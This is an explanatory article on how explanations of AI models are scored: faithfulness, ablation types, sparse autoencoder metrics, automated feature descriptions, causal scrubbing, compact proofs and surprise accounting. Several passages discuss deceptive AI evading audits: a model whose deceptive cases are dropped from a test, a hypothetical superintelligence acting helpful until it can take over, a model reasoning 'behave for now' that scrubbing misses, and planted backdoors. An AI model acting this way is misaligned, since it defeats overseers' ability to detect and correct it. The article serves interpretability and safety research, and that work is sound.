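# Gaming and validity of explanation-quality metrics in AI interpretability

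## How explanations of AI models are scored

Interpretability is the study of what trained AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose how a model is trained but not what it learns, and the result is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore look for explanations of the model's behavior that a person can use. One project can produce millions of explanations, most of them written by other AI models, so researchers need scores that do not require someone to read each one.

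Most of these scores are coverage metrics, which rise as an explanation accounts for more of the model's behaviour or internal activity. An explanation can score well on them while telling readers little, either because it is empty or because it covers only the behaviour that is convenient to explain.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers called an activation for every token. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model assigns every possible next token a number called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

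### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. For example, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody. The correct next word is "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function.

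To test such a claim, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is normalised faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write in this form:

F = (m_C − m_empty) / (m_M − m_empty)

Here m is a measurement of the behaviour, most often a logit difference, which in this case is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The full model M gives m_M, the model with only the circuit C running normally gives m_C, and the model with every component switched off gives m_empty. F is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the empty model and 1 when it matches the full model, so 1 − F is the unexplained share. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the full model, by 3.4 in the circuit and by 0 in the empty model. Then F is 0.85, and 15% of the behaviour is unexplained.

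F can also exceed 1, because a circuit that omits a component pushing towards "John" may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores. One rewards high F, for researchers who want the parts that help with the task, and the other penalises any distance from 1, for those who want to know what the model does. Both summarise F over many circuit sizes, from a thousandth of the connections to all of them.

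In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measure completeness by applying the faithfulness formula to everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since none of the behaviour should remain without it.

All of this depends on what "switched off" means. The general term is ablation, which means replacing an internal signal with something else to see what depends on it. Three replacements are common.

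- Zero ablation sets the signal to 0. It is simple, but as Arora and colleagues point out, it may put the model into a state unlike anything it meets in normal use.
- Mean ablation substitutes the signal's average over many inputs. This keeps its typical level and removes whatever was particular to the current sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, took the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
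- Resample ablation substitutes the value that the signal takes on another input, so the component only ever carries a value it could really have produced.

For the last of these, researchers often choose a counterfactual input, a near-copy of the original with one relevant detail changed. This choice partly defines the behaviour under study. Mueller and colleagues note that if the near-copy replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

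Both m_C and m_empty depend on the kind of ablation, so the same circuit can get different scores under different kinds. This does not always change a study's conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study circuits for six tasks in five models, and their conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

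Heads and neurons make awkward units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to rewrite activations in cleaner units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the model's activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D are parameters the SAE learns, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. Each entry of h measures how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of W_D is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the squared error plus a penalty on total feature activity, scaled by λ. The penalty keeps most features inactive. A dictionary may hold more than a hundred thousand features, of which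 a few dozen are active on any one token.

What an SAE leaves unexplained is the gap between x and x̂. Explained variance compares that gap with the natural spread of the activations:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E means the average over the test data, and x̄ is the mean activation. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0, and one that reproduced every activation perfectly would score 1. Researchers compute even this standard quantity in different ways. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out in online comments in 2025 that SAEBench computed the ratio for each activation separately and then averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to activations near the mean. Heimersheim had compared figures from the two formulas and got results that made no sense. The two turned out to be roughly proportional, so either works as long as all the figures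 being compared use the same one.

The size of an error in the activations might not reflect how much it harms the model's predictions, so SAEBench also reports loss recovered, (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0). H is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token on average. H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with x̂ in place of x, and H_0 is the loss with x set to zero. This is the faithfulness formula with a reconstruction in place of the circuit, and it counts lost predictive ability as the unexplained part.

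### Written descriptions of features

A feature is a direction in a space of numbers, so someone has to work out what it represents. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to do this. In the procedure, now called automated interpretability, a language model reads passages of text on which a neuron or feature is active and writes a short description of what activates it. A second model, or another copy of the first, is given the description but not the actual activations, and predicts where the neuron or feature will be active in other passages. The score measures how accurate those predictions are. OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 got descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

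OpenAI's version is simulation scoring. The predicting model gives each token i a simulated activation s_i, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these and the true activations a_i:

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √[Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)²]

The bars mark averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test. A correlation of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the true ones, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of variance the predictions explain, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained.

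Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a description as a rule for sorting text into active and inactive. In detection, the judging model reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Both methods use the judge's mistakes as the measure of what the description leaves unexplained.

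How to count the mistakes matters. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 post on an early version of this pipeline, tested each feature on 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones. A judge that said "active" every time would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%, with no help from the description. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage:

BA = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of active passages, and TP is the number of those that the judge labels active. N is the number of inactive passages, and TN is the number of those that the judge labels inactive. The judge that labels every passage active now scores ½(1 + 0), or 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

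A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad because it includes uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive, while "the word *stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation scoring tends to penalize the broad description only lightly, because the simulator can mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

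Not all detection scores use balanced accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's automated interpretability score as plain accuracy, the fraction of passages the judge classifies correctly. Detection scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Highlighted words and described activations

A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, highlights the input words that mattered most to the output. Researchers score it by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how much the output changes, or by keeping only those words and measuring how much of the output remains. Any part of the output that the highlighted words don't reproduce is unexplained. This is ablation applied to text, and it has the same weakness as zero ablation, because the model doesn't normally read sentences with words missing. *Understanding AI from the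 Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that some saliency maps highlight parts of the input to which the model is insensitive, and that different methods can disagree substantially about the same input.

The newest kind of explanation method turns an activation directly into prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models as a pair. The first generates a few paragraphs about an activation, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. The score is explained variance, as for an SAE, but the reconstruction uses text instead of a list of active features. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions failed to capture 20% to 40% of the variance.

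### A model that complies 950 times in 1,000

A hypothetical example shows how these scores can go wrong. A model receives 1,000 prompts. It does what the user asks on 950 of them and something else on the other 50. Three people each propose an explanation of the model's behaviour and report the share of that behaviour their explanation fails to predict.

One explanation is the model itself, which matches the model's behavior on all 1,000 prompts and leaves 0% unexplained. Likewise, using the full model M as the circuit C gives an F of 1 for any model and task. Another explanation is that the model always complies, which is wrong on 50 prompts and leaves 5% unexplained. The last explanation is also that the model always complies, but the 50 prompts that contradict it are removed from the test, perhaps on the ground that they are noise, so the unexplained share falls to 0%.

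Other formulas treat these answers differently. In the table, compliance counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Explanation | Prompts in the test | Unexplained | Balanced accuracy | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| "It always complies" | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | −5% |
| "It always complies" | 950 | 0% | undefined | undefined |

Balanced accuracy and explained variance both show that the slogan does no better than a constant guess on the full test. Neither metric detects the person who handed over the model. Once the 50 prompts are removed, neither can be computed, because nothing in the test varies.

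An explanation is *trivial* if it scores well but gives no specific information about how the model works. The copy of the model is the extreme example. Karvonen and colleagues describe a counterpart for SAEs: a dictionary of unlimited size, with one active feature at a time, could in theory act as a lookup table that reconstructs every activation perfectly but offers no insight. The explanation "It always complies" is almost as trivial, and most of its 95% score comes from the mix of cases in the test.

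An explanation is *narrow* if its author offers it as an account of the whole behaviour but it holds only for the inputs or successes on which someone tested it. The slogan tested on 950 prompts is narrow. If the 50 dropped prompts are the ones on which the model deceives its user, the slogan would also mislead a safety auditor. In a real case that looks more innocent, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations did worse on its weaker ones, and that testing only on strong activations would not have revealed the problem.

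### Validity, reliability and gaming

A metric can lack validity, reliability, or both. It is valid if it measures the quality people take it to measure, and reliable if its scores stay the same when irrelevant details of the test change. For example, the number of letters in a description would be a reliable metric, but not a valid measure of whether the description is true.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured reliability for automated interpretability scores. They scored the same features repeatedly while changing one detail of the procedure, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. On their scale a value above 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. In the small model Pythia-160M, simulation scored 0.86 when they merely reworded the descriptions. When they drew a fresh sample of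 active passages from the same body of text, it scored −0.02, which is no consistency at all. Average scores barely moved in most of these tests, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have noticed nothing.

Validity is harder to establish because it requires an independent idea of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an SAE as the degree to which its directions line up with meaningful features, which explained variance does not measure. For written descriptions, one available standard is human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But fuzzing is also the metric that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under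 every change they tried. Human ratings of how well a description fits the text also do not test what the feature does inside the model.

Gaming means earning a higher score in a way that does not improve the explanation. It is sometimes deliberate, as when someone removes the 50 prompts knowing that they hurt the score, but often it is unintentional. A program that generates ten thousand candidate explanations and keeps the best scorer will find whatever the metric overlooks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method, where the score is also the training target. That target does not require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation contains, so they use other means to keep it in plain English, such as starting the writer off on ordinary summaries.

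Goodhart's law, formulated by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens, only one of which involves an opponent with its own goals. The mildest comes from noise alone. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the top scorer from a large pool tends to select for errors that raise the score, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. They consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. Stronger optimization can also produce explanations for which a higher score no longer indicates higher quality, as with the SAE that became a lookup table.

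Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would keep rewarding explanations that cover more of the model's behaviour but test coverage more strictly, for instance with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Others would penalise longer explanations, so that nobody gains by submitting the whole model as the explanation. A third group would rather test the metrics, by scoring null baselines, which are explanations known to be empty, alongside real ones. A fourth would judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or do.

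## The case for rewarding explanations that cover more

Researchers can compute a coverage metric using only the model and some test inputs, without knowing how the model really works. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind most behaviours of most models, so a score that compared each explanation with that mechanism would be useless in practice.

It also reveals omissions. A list of ten important attention heads can look complete until a researcher removes an eleventh and the score falls, showing that the model relied on that head too. Because the score is computed mechanically, researchers can recompute it after every revision of an explanation or have a program search thousands of candidate explanations.

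Supporters add that high coverage is hard to get by luck. A language model uses an enormous number of regularities to predict text, so anyone who can account for most of its performance in terms a person can follow has presumably found many of them.

### Causal scrubbing

The circuit tests described so far check which components matter, but not what those components compute. If a researcher says "this head tests whether the first number is above 3", ablating everything else supports the claim that this head matters, but doesn't test whether it makes that comparison. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced a method that tests both parts of the claim.

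The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part is irrelevant. In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test then works backwards from the output.

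1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
2. Under the hypothesis, only D's answer matters to the output. So pick at random another input for which D should also say "true", such as (8, 0, 4), and use that for D.
3. D needs A and B. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, as 8 is. For B, pick any input whose second number is not above 3, as 0 is not. For C, pick any input at all.
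4. Inside A only the first number should matter, so replace the other two with numbers from yet another random input. Do the same for everything B should ignore.
5. Run the model on this patchwork, compare its output with the right answer for the reference input, and average the loss over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should make the model worse on average. They can be drastic: in one of Redwood's experiments a single run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. The score is the share of the loss recovered:

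loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the average loss of the untouched model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_shuffled is the loss when researchers randomly pair the model's outputs with the right answers. The formula matches SAEBench's loss recovered metric except for its zero point. The result can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that it means little as a fraction. It mainly helps researchers compare hypotheses.

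The method uses resample ablation because an "irrelevant" part is supposed to carry no information the task needs, and a model could perform well without a part that does carry such information. Suppose a model normally relies on module M2, but its training randomly switched modules off, so it learned to use M3 instead when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 would barely reduce performance, so M2 would look irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input would give the model wrong information, and its performance would drop.

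The method can work well on problems with a known answer. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests it on a hand-built program that adds four digits in a fixed order, using 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Hypotheses that only swapped the first two digits did equally well, as they should, because the sum of those digits is the same in either order. Loss increased with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

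Redwood's study of induction shows how the metric exposes an omission. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence: if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the model predicts B. In the popular account, one head records which token came before each token, and a second head uses that record to find B. Redwood tested this account on a two-layer model, using text where induction was likely to help, and the account recovered only 35% of the loss. Without that score, the researchers would have had little reason to doubt the account. They then revised it to let the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information about the current position through, and allow for three heads that look at repeated tokens. The revised account recovered 86%.

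A figure like 86% is harder to interpret. Redwood also studied a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, and the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57, or about 87% on Redwood's scale. Shuffled answers are a very lenient baseline here because the model is extremely confident, which makes the loss from wrong answers very large. The scrubbed model stays confident too, so its outputs may still carry a lot of information despite the poor loss. But 72% plainly doesn't mean that the researchers had understood 72% of the model. A few months after publication, one of them wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. They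 would have been inclined to believe an explanation that scored 95%, but they did not know what to make of lower scores.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, nevertheless called the metric the most reasonable one available by a large margin. He later commented on the post that the metric's main contribution was negative results, and that other researchers had been slow to adopt it partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed out that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under it.

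### How an empty or wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that the hypothesis permits. A researcher who submits the whole model as its own explanation, with every value marked as important, scores 100% because the only permitted swaps replace a value with an identical one. At the other extreme, the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs permits every swap and scores 0%.

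A vague hypothesis is protected in the same way. "This part of the network sorts a list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses, because it describes only the input and output. Adding detail can only subject the hypothesis to more swaps. On the parentheses model, Redwood's account of the three main heads scored 88% with added detail about two of them, 84% with added detail about the third, and 72% with both sets of details. Someone who cared only about the score would have stopped at 88% and known less about the model. Some of the improvement in the induction study may have the same cause, since letting more information through also rules out swaps. Redwood's researchers say they prefer specific explanations, all else being equal, but they built the method to test whether an explanation is faithful and left specificity to the researcher's judgement. One possible fix is to penalize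 explanations for their length.

Errors can also cancel. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a program is meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. It adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake. The false hypothesis being tested is that the program ignores the last entry, so scrubbing replaces that entry at random, with four equally likely results.

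| Last entry | Replaced by | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, and 6 with shuffled answers. The loss recovered is therefore (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, even though the hypothesis is false. In a second example, the task requires combining two bits, the program returns only the first, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The error is 0.5 with or without scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls* counts this as 100% too, although shuffled answers also give an error of 0.5, so the formula strictly gives 0/0.

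Checking individual inputs would reveal the mistake in the table. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested averaging the absolute change in loss on each input. In the table that average is 1, while the difference between the two average losses is 0. Redwood compared averages because part of any model's behaviour is noise. A strict comparison on each input would require researchers to explain the noise too, and even an untrained network that does nothing of interest. Still, some of Redwood's researchers later began to look at individual inputs.

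Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes or has parts that hurt its performance, and real models have such parts. In 2026 a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, described a connection in a trained language model that boosts a token after "IN" even though that token never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the model's loss worse. A hypothesis that scrubs it away gains a little performance, which could hide a drop in performance elsewhere. Redwood's researchers warn of a similar problem with heads that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead. If the test contains only inputs on which the rule works, those heads look purely harmful, and an explanation can score better by leaving them out. The researchers propose letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis, choosing whatever changes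 the scrubbed model's behaviour most. If the hypothesis left out something important, the adversary can add it and show that the score changes.

### Kovarik's objection

More careful averaging would not help with behaviour that never appears in the test. In *All of VojtaKovarik's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, Vojta Kovarik imagined a misaligned superintelligence X that acts exactly like a helpful assistant A except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" accounts for 100% of the loss on any test without such a chance, and anyone who relies on it may die. Kovarik argued that, to be safe, researchers would have to explain the loss on the inputs that matter. Since they can't tell in advance which those are, they would have to explain all of the loss on every possible input. The one exception is if people ran the explanation in place of the model,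 since the explanation lacks the hidden behaviour.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody expects the percentage itself to give the warning. He said interpretability researchers want to understand the model's internals, and the circuit they find in X should contain a "can I take over the world" node. This reply works only if the explanation describes internals, which "X is behaving as A" does not. Even then, the metric gives little help in finding the node. If the node outputs "no" on every test input, swapping its output between inputs changes nothing. A circuit without the node then scores just as well as one with it, so researchers would have to find the node some other way.

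Kwa also mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses explanations without requiring anyone to understand them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the aim with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and its users want to know whether that prediction is based on the diamond staying put or on someone tampering with the cameras. In Kwa's version, researchers explain the model's ordinary behaviour and then flag any new behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover. The test set therefore doesn't need to include the dangerous input, but the detector must flag that input when it arrives, which is still demanding. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports detectors that discriminated very well on some tasks but not on all of them.

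Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, defended the metric as a measure of progress. Greenblatt argued that researchers who can explain a high fraction of the loss in a way humans understand must have achieved something impressive, at least on tasks that no simple algorithm solves. Kovarik, who had originally claimed that the metric was not a good one, largely accepted this and now said that it was not enough to get guarantees.

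Much depends here on how researchers enforce "human-understandable". "X is behaving as A" is a clear sentence, but nobody can calculate a loss from it without a working copy of A. If A is another neural network, the explanation only replaces one system people don't understand with another. A rule that everything needed to compute the score must be understandable would therefore exclude Kovarik's example, but not a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three. The online essay *Dmitry's Koan* observes that such a table, which a personal computer can handle and which involves no learning, explains almost all the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model when the starting point is a network with random weights. People can understand the table completely, and predicting web text is not a task with a simple algorithm, but the table contains almost nothing that makes a large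 model worth studying.

Measuring coverage on a linear scale is misleading because the first improvements over a random network are easier to achieve than the last. Bushnaq made this point about SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but a linear scale counts them the same. If an untrained model has a loss of 11 and a trained one has a loss of 2, an explanation that reaches 3 recovers 89% of the improvement, even though a model with a loss of 3 may be far less capable. Researchers could instead estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as well as the explanation, though this is hard because it requires data on a range of smaller models. They could also test on tasks that weaker models fail. If a weaker model scores half as well as the one under study, an explanation that preserves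 80% of the score must capture something the weaker model lacks. Greenblatt's argument is much more convincing when researchers measure coverage in one of these ways.

Greenblatt treated simple algorithmic tasks separately. Anyone can write a program whose outputs match those of a network that sorts lists, but the match doesn't show how the network sorts them. For these tasks Greenblatt wanted a check such as causal scrubbing, which tests whether the steps of the explanation correspond to parts of the model. This reply again requires an explanation of internals, and a fairly detailed one, since "it sorts the list" passes causal scrubbing as a single step.

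Greenblatt's boldest claim was that if researchers could account for 99.9% of the loss on data like the training data, and confirm it with something like causal scrubbing, they would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. They might still die because of the remaining 0.1%, or because of something that ordinary training did not produce, such as a planted backdoor.

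An explanation that scores 99.9% can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, and each missed case raises the explanation's loss by 50 times the average gap between the shuffled loss and the model's loss. Missing every case would lower the score by 0.05 percentage points. Greenblatt expected researchers to catch the reasoning behind the misbehaviour, not the misbehaviour itself. In the usual stories about deceptive AI, the model reasons about whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, including many on which it decides to behave, so researchers who had explained 99.9% of the loss would have had to explain that reasoning.

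Whether they would notice it depends on what the reasoning does on the test inputs. If the model works out what its overseers want to see for each input, and this shapes its answers, scrubbing the reasoning would hurt its performance, and any explanation that left the reasoning out would score lower. But if the model reaches the same conclusion every time, "behave for now", scrubbing it changes nothing, just as with Kwa's node. Nobody has been able to test this on a large model. Redwood's best scores, on models far simpler than any chatbot, were well short of 99.9%, and Shlegeris wrote in the later comment that no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy.

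## The case for charging an explanation for its length

Under causal scrubbing, a researcher can score 100% by submitting the whole model as its own explanation. One remedy is to penalise explanations for their length. A copy of the model then receives one of the largest penalties, while an empty explanation receives none but leaves all the behaviour unaccounted for. Extra detail improves the score only if the gain in behaviour explained outweighs the added penalty.

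Penalizing an explanation for its length requires a unit of length. Researchers have tried using the amount of computation needed to check the explanation and the number of coincidences it relies on.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into mathematical proofs and measured the proofs' length in arithmetic operations. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. They then proved lower bounds on this accuracy, such as "this model is right at least 95% of the time". A tight bound is one close to the true accuracy.

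At one extreme, the null proof establishes that a model is right at least 0% of the time, which takes no work and is true of any model. At the other, the brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives an exact bound but takes about 140 trillion operations and uses no understanding of the model.

The proofs in between use facts about how the models work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number gets the most, and the head then copies what it attends to. One proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on more complicated ones. This leaves far fewer cases to check. The researchers call it the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the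 number of possible tokens. Proofs that need even less computation group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Null | almost none | 0% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Neither trivial extreme does well on both length and guarantee, since the null proof guarantees nothing and the brute-force proof is enormously long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for comparing explanations, presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

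Proofs also block some of the tricks that work on causal scrubbing. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the model to the values that would lower its accuracy most. Errors can't cancel out, because the proof adds them up. Researchers can't drop awkward inputs either, because the theorem covers all 16.8 million. A researcher who misunderstands the model gets a looser bound, never one above the true accuracy. Some of the proofs that take less computation treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number being attended to. These proofs tended to give tighter bounds for models in which this was closer to the truth, but the relationship was weak. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, it accounted for only 41% of the variation.

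Worst-case assumptions can compound until a proof is too weak to be useful. Attention in these models depends on a product of four matrices. Approximating the whole product by its main component causes only a small error. But if the researchers approximate each matrix separately and assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. Two of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed an accuracy of about 0.0003% for models that were almost always right. These two guarantees were this weak even though the models had only one layer, no MLP blocks and a very simple task. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights.

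### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work, but considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper in 2024, attributes this to the strictness of proof, which must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. These unrelated interactions usually follow no pattern and do little harm, but showing that something has no pattern can be extremely hard. For instance, mathematicians have good reason to think that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, but have not been able to prove it.

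People believe the claim about π anyway, because they treat the digits as random until someone finds a pattern. ARC wants to explain neural networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation is a best guess based on the assumption that the parts of a computation are unrelated, apart from any structure researchers have pointed out. The guess changes if someone later points out more structure.

Interpretability researchers already accept explanations without proof. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron that also seems to detect curves, they conclude that the first helps the second. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, but in practice they generally don't consider that possibility unless there is evidence for it.

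ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but uses estimates of the errors instead of worst-case values. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

A heuristic estimate can be too high. Someone who wants to make a model look good could point out only the patterns that suggest high accuracy and omit the rest. In a proof, by contrast, omissions can only weaken the guarantee.

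### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes to score heuristic explanations by how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is available, plus how surprising the explanation itself is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is taken into account. They correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but because they share a unit, researchers can add them.

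ARC's worked example is a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the halves. NOT gates are scattered among the connections. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs even though its gates look random.

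Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 1 bit per input, or 256 bits in total.

The last gate is an OR. An AND was equally likely, so specifying the gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, and the bit for the gate brings the total to 107.25.

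Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, and each had an even chance of fitting the pattern, so describing it takes 15 bits on top of the 1 already used. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the first layer and shrinks by half at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Since an OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, disagreement makes TRUE more likely. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits of description gives a total of 107.17.

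Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds another 7 bits. Together with the NOT pattern, it makes the bottom half's output the opposite of the top half's. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
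|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

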